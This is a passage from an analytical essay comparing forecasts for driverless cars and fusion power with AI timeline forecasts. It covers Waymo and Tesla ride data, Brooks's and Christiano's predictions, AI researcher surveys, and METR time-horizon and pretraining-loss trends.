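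The fleet is nonetheless growing quickly. An estimate Brooks cites for August 2025 totals about 1,800 cars in five cities, and the Bloomberg figures a year later total at least 3,600. The 2018 minivan order would have been 17 times as large as that later total.

Waymo has one other rival in the United States with driverless cars in public service, Amazon's Zoox. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, opened in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its riders could travel only between a few approved places, such as casinos, according to Fortune (2025). It began charging for rides there in August 2026. Brooks thinks that if Waymo and Zoox both fail, nobody else will raise the money to try again for many years.

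### Rides and miles in California

California makes companies report their driverless rides, so its figures are unusually detailed. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data for the third quarter covered in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than in September 2025 and Waymo's highest monthly total in the state so far.

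Growth within 2026 has been slower than that. Rides in the quarter came to 4.08 million, 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, and September's weekly rate was only 8% above April's. Waymo had stopped using freeways on 19 May after several safety incidents and did not resume until the end of July, which probably explains some of the summer dip. (California's order of November, which took the cars off its freeways again, came after these figures.)

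Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the quarter, up 18% from the previous quarter and nearly double the total a year earlier. They had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may be driving around new areas before they open, or that the freeway pause left cars badly spread out. The data do not show which explanation is correct. Total miles alone would have overstated the service's growth that quarter.

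In February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) quoted one of the company's chief executives as saying it was "on track" for over a million rides a week by the end of the year. California had roughly 58% of Waymo's fleet in September. If cars in other states were as busy as those in California, which seems generous for cities where Waymo had just started service, the company was giving about 600,000 rides a week nationally. Rides would then have had to grow by two-thirds in three months to reach a million, whereas California's rides took a year to grow by half.

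Revenue is also still small. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several other ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla gave its first paid robotaxi rides in Austin on 22 June 2025, with about ten cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk said Austin would have 500 cars by the end of the year. In November he said the fleet would double, which would take it from about 30 cars to about 60. He had also promised robotaxi service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Brooks found it in none of those cities when the year ended.

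During 2026 Tesla began expanding to other Texas cities and Miami, and removed the employee from some cars. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a summer 2026 review of his forecasts, that all of Tesla's robotaxis had a person either in a front seat or in a chase car right behind. Steve Shaw, a reader whose comment CleanTechnica published, adds that about 500 of the cars, in the San Francisco area, had ordinary human drivers, and that Tesla included their miles in its robotaxi total. These details should be treated with some caution, because Brooks is a harsh critic of Musk and a reader's comment is weak evidence.

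According to Hudson Labs, the software that Tesla sells to private owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was still level 2 in July 2026, meaning the owner had to watch the road. Tesla entered the second half of 2026 with neither the unsupervised self-driving car that Musk had forecast in 2015 nor the huge fleet of driverless taxis he had forecast in 2019.

### Brooks's dates and his scoring

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, when much of the industry was promising services within three years. He thinks many readers found him very pessimistic. Eight years later, he judges that the predictions held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

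A "no earlier than" date is easy to get right. It fails only if the event comes sooner, so it holds even if the event never comes. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a nearly perfect record and would have told us nothing. Brooks's dates are useful because some of the events could plausibly have happened before the dates he gave.

His prediction that ten cities would not have the service before 2025 was one of those, and the total reached ten in February 2026. He was less accurate about the form of the service. He imagined cars that would be driverless at some hours and have human drivers at others, which he now thinks is unlikely before 2050.

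He also expected driverless taxis to start with marked stops, like a bus, and said this would not happen before 2021. Zoox's Las Vegas service looks much like his description, but Waymo skipped that stage. If any restricted service counts, Waymo's opening in October 2020 came a few months before his date, although it ran in Phoenix's suburbs, not the city itself.

Brooks predicted that driverless services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. That date is still a year away, but he declared the prediction correct in the summer of 2026, and he was surely right. Waymo would have to expand from 15 cities to 50 by the end of 2027, and it had talked only of serving more than 20. Brooks had meant cars with no human help at all, but for this prediction he agreed to count services like Waymo's, in which people advise the cars remotely.

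Rodney Brooks's worst miss was his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. At the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He kept to his criteria and did not count it, because there were "humans in the loop".

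He argues in his defense that in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean that the car would manage alone. But the SAE definition allows remote advice as long as the car does the driving, and the wording of his prediction didn't exclude it. Counting cars that receive remote advice doesn't change the result for his 50-city prediction, since even this easier version won't happen in time. But it would make his 2032 prediction wrong by about eight years.

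His better objection, which he makes only in passing, is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, so he can't choose locations entirely freely. That bears on what he predicted, but it seems a small shortfall in a service that will take a rider between most parts of the city.

Urmson lengthened his timeline between forecasts. In a 2015 talk he said that his elder son, then 11, would be old enough for a driving license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy didn't need one. By 2019 he was talking about small deployments within five years and a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. The small deployments came on time, but the phase-in has barely started, so nobody will be able to score that forecast for decades.

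### Cars for private owners

GM's executives predicted driverless taxis too early for San Francisco, and Brooks, a skeptic, predicted them too late. GM's date for a service in a dense city was the end of 2019, while Brooks said that no service before 2032 would let riders choose their pickup and drop-off points. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, four and a half years after GM's date and seven and a half years before Brooks's. Cruise's service was rougher and at first covered only part of the city, but counting it would make GM's error smaller and Brooks's larger.

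No such compromise would have worked for cars that people own. BMW's forecast and Musk's forecasts of 2015 and 2016 were about privately owned cars. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that needed no driver, and his own list gave no date for one. As of December 2026, nobody sells a car that will take its owner anywhere while the owner sleeps, and driverless-taxi companies are expanding one city at a time.

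## Forecasts, targets and shifting definitions

The tables for fusion and driverless cars give a slip ratio to every dated statement, as if each speaker had been trying to predict when something would happen. Many were doing something else. Lists of missed dates commonly mix four kinds of statement:

- A calibrated forecast gives a probability, and the forecaster wants events she puts at 30% to happen about 30% of the time. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer's 30% chance for SPARC by 2025 is an example.
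- An engineering target is a date that a team works towards. Managers often choose one that the team can meet only if little goes wrong. Livermore's ignition deadline of September 2012 was a target.
- A fundraising claim is a date that the speaker gives to people whose money he wants, such as the million robotaxis that Musk promised investors for 2020.
- A repeated joke is a number that people pass on because everyone knows it, such as fusion being 30 years away.

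The same statement can be both a forecast and a target. When General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in 2019, its engineers were presumably working to the same date.

None of the 27 entries in the two tables included a probability. Twenty came from organizations trying to build the technology, or from people who ran them, so averaging the slip ratios would mostly measure how far builders miss their own published dates. Those dates can be far from what people in the field expect, as ITER's was in 2021.

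Suppose ten companies each announce a date, and their engineers privately give each date a 20% chance of being met. If all ten miss, every announcement was wrong, but the engineers' forecasts were much better. The engineers expected about two successes, and if the projects were independent, the chance of none was 0.8^10, or about 11%. Someone who scores only the announcements will conclude that the whole field, including the engineers, was badly overconfident.

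### Christiano's bets

The best record of what informed people believed about driverless cars is a set of bets that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, lost money on. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets.

That April he put the probability at 60%, which at even odds meant an expected gain of 20 cents for each dollar bet (0.6 minus 0.4). He accepted this thin margin because he wanted to stake out a position and make many bets. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast itself. He made the general argument that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. People in the technology industry and in universities thought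 50% was too high, and the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. His own probability fell to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018.

When the bets came due, he thought one city, Phoenix, might have met the terms. He said he should have given a probability of 30% to 40%, based on the evidence available in 2016. He said 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the exact date depended on things nobody could foresee, such as the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing.

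The outcome can't settle that last claim. Christiano's original 60% forecast implied a 40% chance of a miss, his revised 35% forecast implied 65%, and a skeptic's 10% forecast implied 90%. The miss therefore favors the skeptic over Christiano's original view by a little more than two to one, but over his revised view by only about 1.4 to one. The dozen bets add no further evidence, since they all depended on much the same event.

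When asked for a new estimate in 2023, he gave a median of about two and a half years, or around January 2026, until members of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. (He had first typed two years and changed it within a minute, which he mentioned to show how stable the number was.) Waymo's tenth city came on 24 February 2026, but one of the ten was Orlando, which is too small to be among the 50 largest. Nashville became the tenth qualifying city on 7 April, for a slip ratio of about 1.1. If only services open to everyone count, the date is 14 October and the ratio is 1.3. Even the 2016 bet, read as a median, has a ratio of only about 1.4.

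### Promoters and experts

Christiano doubted the usual story that people had been wildly overoptimistic about driverless cars, because the evidence for it was company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk's statements. Valuations are weak evidence because an investor who gives a company a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion can reasonably value it at up to about $10 billion.

The carmakers' announcements are a problem for this view because they show that public optimism went far beyond one man. Ford, BMW and General Motors all named years, and on Brooks's strict count, every executive prediction in his chart that had come due by the end of 2025 failed.

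But the announcements all came from companies with cars to sell or investors to keep, and they may not have reflected what the engineers thought. The year BMW and Ford named 2021, three insiders told Christiano that even odds on 2023 were crazy. His question was harder than Ford's because it required ten cities, but the gap in confidence is still large. However, we have only his memory of those three conversations, and engineers were sometimes optimistic in public too, as Urmson was in 2015 about his son's driving license.

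The objection is therefore right about what experts seem to have believed, but wrong if it means that only a few loud people gave bad dates. Someone who relied on the dates companies gave would have been much further off than someone who asked the people writing the software.

The speakers' incentives explain much of this. A company that names a near date attracts investors, customers and recruits, and loses little if it misses that date. Skeptics also have reasons to slant their views. Brooks writes that he wants "to claim accuracy" in his predictions, and he contrasts Waymo's remote helpers with his own company's warehouse robots, which work without them. People who bet money at least lose it if they are wrong in either direction.

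AI forecasters have similar incentives. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that marketing motivates some of the grandest claims. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the organizers of a survey of AI researchers had complained about a few powerful people drowning out a wide range of views.

So far, though, promoters of AI have been less wrong than promoters of driverless cars. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events they expected in six months took six to 18, a slip ratio between 1 and 3. The result suits Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI by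 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also lists his own misses, and the largest were underestimates of progress.

By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known claims and marked four as missed, including Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the website is unsigned, and a claim that misses its date can still come true a few months later.

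### Definitions that move

Even an honest forecast can't be scored if its terms were never defined. In fusion, "breakeven" has been such a term. The National Ignition Facility's December 2022 shot produced more energy than the laser light delivered to the target, but only about 1% as much as the electricity used to fire the laser. An optimist who had predicted breakeven by 2022 and a skeptic who had predicted it would not happen by then could both claim to be right.

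The meaning of "self-driving" has shifted further. It once meant a family car that would go anywhere without a driver, and it now mostly means a taxi that works within set limits. Tesla, however, kept the old meaning in the name of a level 2 product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Anyone who predicted in 2015 that people would soon buy full self-driving can point to that product, even though a driver must supervise it.

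Skeptics can use the same trick in reverse by making the definition stricter once the event looks likely. Brooks's refusal to count Waymo's San Francisco service against his 2032 date has this effect, whatever his reasons. He correctly notes that Waymo relies on agents whom riders can call, staff who can send the cars instructions, and gig workers who shut doors that riders leave open. But none of these people drives the cars, so the service is still level 4.

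He has a stronger case with flying cars. In 2018 he meant a vehicle that could both drive on a road and fly. Companies have since used the name for electric helicopters with no wheels. If one of those went on sale tomorrow, he would be right to say his prediction had not failed.

Betting money on a forecast doesn't remove the problem. When Christiano conceded his bets, readers asked about Cruise, which had started or announced service in about eight cities. Some of that service was open only to people from a waiting list, and one reader in San Francisco could use it in half the city between 10 pm and 5 am. Christiano had lost even if all eight cities counted, because he needed ten. With two more cities, the winner would have depended on what the bettors meant by "available".

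### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a question's wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

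| Question | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task would seem able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think of obstacles. Some people may also have forecast when machines would be adopted, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

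That confusion has spread to people who cite the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the later date, 2116, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question excluded deployment. A reader who takes 2116 as a deployment milestone and 2047 as a capability milestone would conclude that researchers expect a 69-year wait between invention and use, which the survey did not ask about.

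The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents named the years when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead. For all tasks, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved after 2022.

The movement is probably real, because each round used nearly the same questions in the same mix. The date for all tasks moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by an average of only one year, though most were so near that they had little room to move. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add in the journal version of the paper that researchers in 2023 gave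 later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, even though their date for all tasks was 14 years earlier.

About 15% of the people invited took part, and AI Impacts, which organized the survey, advises in its *FAQ* that the answers be treated as rough estimates. It has now published a further round, from late 2024, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought".

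On one question, the 2024 forecast seems to have been less accurate than the 2023 one. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that the median answer in the 2024 round was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the slip ratio is about 0.06. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

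Other panels forecast a narrower milestone and gave a similar date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters as a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

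Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from different people. A footnote in the same report also defines AGI as beating the top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

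### The companies' dates

AI companies and their leaders have attached their dates to different milestones. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei avoided the term AGI and described "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which he thought could come as early as 2026. Whether such AI has arrived depends on which fields one counts as relevant. Elon Musk's target, AI smarter than any human, was stricter than either and had the earliest date.

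Independent forecasters have also moved their dates closer. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025 (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was still predicting an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November the group's headline forecast was for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Its members now think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The most bullish of them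 had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Nine days after that update, Croxton (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

AGI, an automated researcher and superintelligence are different events, so these reports don't amount to one forecast that keeps getting shorter. Even the same label can have different definitions. Grace and colleagues use "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do every task, including wiring a house, and their median date is 2047. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the phrase covers only cognitive tasks, and the median date is 2030. Some of the 17-year gap must come from leaving out physical work, and some from asking different people.

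### The carry-over test

Loose definitions fail the first part of the carry-over test because they did not delay fusion plants or driverless cars. They change how a forecast is scored but not when the event happens, so they give no reason to add years to an AI forecast. They do give a reason to doubt comparisons between dates that refer to different events. The problem is worst for AGI, which has no agreed test. Transformative AI would eventually show up in output and employment figures, although its forecasters rarely say how large the change would have to be.

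Promotional dates did not delay fusion or driverless cars, but they did make the published forecasts too early, and AI has many such dates. How much to correct for this depends on where a forecaster gets her date. If it comes from a company's chief executive, she should assume a longer wait. Todd's record suggests multiplying the wait by up to three for claims about the next few months, and car companies' forecasts over several years were further off. A date from a survey of researchers needs little correction for promotion, and on mathematics the researchers' forecasts seem to have been far too late.

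In 2023, Christiano gave transformative AI, by which he meant AI as economically useful as cheap simulations of any human expert, about a 30% chance by July 2033, close to the chance he thought he should have given the robotaxis. He noted that people who worked on driverless cars had thought 30% too high for robotaxis, while the AI researchers whose judgment he most respected thought it too low for transformative AI. This is weaker evidence than a survey because he chose whom to respect, but it is a reason not to assume that insiders are always the optimists.

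### Forecasts that can be scored

A forecast can be scored if a stranger could settle it without asking the forecaster what she meant. It needs an event with a threshold, a date, a probability, any conditions, and a person or source that decides. In the *State of AI Report*, the investor Nathan Benaich adds a useful rule: a prediction with several parts succeeds only if all of them do, so nobody can score only the easiest part. Under that rule, he gave last year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that the last of Benaich's nine new predictions, published in October 2026, reads only "AGI 2027".

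| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated driving in series production; no limits stated | 2021 | None | Nobody named |
| Christiano, 2016 | Self-driving ride services in ten US cities | July 2023 | 60% | The two bettors |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 50% | Nobody named |
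| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, with thresholds for skill, tasks and cost | 2050 | 50%, if it comes before 2100 | A majority of its panel |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best people | 2027 | More than 50%, if nobody slows down | The company, which need not tell anyone |
| Benaich, 2026 | "AGI" | 2027 | None | Benaich |

Letting a panel decide has a drawback, because its members then forecast each other's opinions. In the same institute's 2025 survey, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress",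 the average answer would be 23% even if nobody thought rapid progress was 23% likely. The institute later corrected the wording.

A few more words would have made Christiano's bet clear: "By 1 July 2023, any adult can hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat, without an invitation and at most hours of the day, in at least ten US cities. Remote advice is allowed." Skeptics' forecasts need the same care. "Not before 2032" would be easier to score with a probability and a sentence on whether cars with remote helpers count.

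## Progress curves and the speed of the next attempt

A forecaster who distrusts promised dates can extend a trend instead. She picks a quantity that has doubled at a steady rate, chooses the value that would count as success, and works out when the trend will reach it:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

A measure that stands at 10 and doubles every year reaches a threshold of 80 after three doublings, or three years. Mistakes in the threshold and the doubling time affect this wait differently. If the threshold should have been ten times higher, the wait grows by 3.3 doublings. If the doubling time should have been twice as long, the whole wait doubles.

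Anyone can redo this calculation, which makes it easier to check than an executive's promise. It still fails if the inputs behind the growth stop growing or if the threshold turns out not to be the goal, and both happened to the best-known curve in fusion.

### The triple product

In the late 1960s the Soviet T-3 machine persuaded Western physicists that tokamaks were worth building. By the mid-1990s the best tokamaks had a triple product roughly ten thousand times higher. That is about 13 doublings in 27 years, or one every two years, close to the rate at which chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip. (Fusion researchers often quote 1.8 years.)

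Suppose a power plant needs about ten times the 1996 record, which is the right order of magnitude. The formula gives 3.3 doublings, or just under seven years, so tokamaks would have reached that level in about 2003. But in August 2025 Wurzel and Hsu still listed a 1996 result from the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor in Princeton as the tokamak record. If the trend had continued, the record would by then have been more than 20,000 times higher.

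The trend stopped because each rise had depended on a better and usually bigger machine, and nobody was building the next one, although the physics behind the curve still held. Density times temperature is pressure, and a magnetic field of a given strength can hold only so much of it. Once a tokamak is near that limit and hot enough, the remaining way to raise the triple product is to keep the heat in for longer. A larger plasma does that because heat takes longer to leak out. The next step was ITER, whose plasma is designed to have about ten times the volume of the largest then in use. As the Astral Codex Ten reviewer explained, no country would pay for such a machine alone.

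A stronger magnetic field is the other way forward because it can hold plasma at higher pressure in a smaller machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems therefore spent its first three years on magnets.

The triple product was also an imperfect stand-in for fusion gain. Density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but temperature can't substitute for either. Much of Princeton's record came from ion temperatures above 40,000 electron volts (over 450 million degrees), hotter than the range in which a higher triple product reliably means more gain. In 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached a higher gain, about 0.67, with a lower triple product.

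MagLIF, a device at Sandia National Laboratories, crushes a metal tube of fuel with an electric current. One of its shots reached the triple product at which a hot tokamak would break even, but its fuel was at 2,600 electron volts, while the break-even figure assumes about 20,000. Someone judging progress by the triple product alone would have declared success much too early.

The triple product can also fall while fusion performance improves. The National Ignition Facility's best shots have a lower triple product than earlier ones because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting the facility's triple product after August 2021 and plot its gain instead.

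JET's last campaigns set records for the fusion energy released in one pulse, with 59 million joules in 2021 and 69 million in 2023. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, but its researchers were rehearsing long pulses for ITER, not trying to beat the 1997 gain. A chart of record tokamak gains would show no progress after 1997, although the field was learning how to run a reactor.

### METR's time horizons

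The AI curve that people extrapolate most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff collect software and research-engineering tasks and pay skilled people to do them. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeed at it. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to task length. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours.

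OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Horizons then doubled a little less than twice a year until 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Growth has since become faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update to the data, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year.

Progress on this curve outpaced a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, more than half of the growth she had expected for the whole year came within weeks.

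The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the chance of success is 80%, and it is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an 80% horizon of 55 minutes and a 50% horizon of about six and a half hours. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate of at least 80%, and a higher one for many jobs.

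A forecast can shift by years depending on which of the two horizons and which doubling time it uses. The table starts from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and shows when the trend would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success: 12 hours | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 80% success: 1 hour 10 minutes | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

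The starting values are uncertain too. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the tests contain few very long tasks and METR had to guess how long people would need for some of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that factor would shift every date in the first column by about five months, much less than choosing the 80% horizon does.

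One untested bias could affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert.

Doubling the length of a task may add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Some of the past growth in task length required little improvement in the models, so a constant doubling time need not reflect constant progress.

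A larger question is whether reaching a long horizon on these tasks would mean reaching the goal. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies train models heavily on that kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time companies began training "reasoning" models in 2024. Progress continued at its old pace on the fourth, which tests programming with only five attempts and no outside tools, a skill that recent training has not emphasized.

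METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, METR had asked the maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, according to METR's *Notes*.

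Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for AI on their own internal work with those that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios look worse than they are. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, the internal work lags the extrapolated curve by about 20 months. Some of the gap may also come from errors in estimating horizons from benchmark scores. But Naam finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations, and if that continues, the lag will grow.

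Like the triple product, time horizons can reach a forecaster's threshold without producing the result she wanted. This cause of missed dates carries over to AI, but it affects forecasts of transformative AI more than forecasts of capability on tasks whose results can be checked. It is also a smaller problem for a company that wants to automate its own programming, because much of that work comes with tests.

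### Pretraining loss

AI companies train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks, and training adjusts it according to which attempts succeed. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. At those rates, nine months of the new trend reduce the loss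 by more than three years of the old one.

This does not mean that AI is now improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet OpenAI's models became far more capable, mainly through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A forecaster tracking only loss would have concluded in 2025 that AI had stalled.

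Loss has broken from its trend in a way that the index scores have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, describes a METR note of 5 December that tries to explain the mismatch. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. It says the note has had less review than its usual reports.

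The sudden fall may also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. One of its executives described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had, all of which it can do only once. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI progress, suspects that the bend in the curve may come from the way progress was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

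These objections weaken the case for extending the steep line, but they don't show that it will flatten. If the steep stretch came from catching up, the curve should return to its old slope once the backlog is gone, and that stretch had lasted only about nine months when OpenAI published. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

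OpenAI's flat years are the closest AI has come to repeating the triple product's stall. They ended differently because the company put more effort into reinforcement learning when pretraining stopped producing gains, and capability kept rising. Fusion researchers could also change approach, for example by using stronger magnets, but they took decades to try.

A company that spends 5% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can raise the share to 50%, a tenfold increase, without buying more chips, but it can't repeat that increase. If this shift explains why time horizons have doubled faster since 2024, the doubling time should lengthen once the shares stop rising, unless total computing power grows faster. METR warned in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that the existing pace already needed investment that might prove unsustainable.

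### The time between attempts

JET made its first plasma in 1983, and ITER, its much larger intended successor, should begin research in 2034. That is 51 years between one attempt and the next, including 28 years after governments signed the ITER agreement. SPARC, at about nine years from announcement to completion, is fast for a fusion project.

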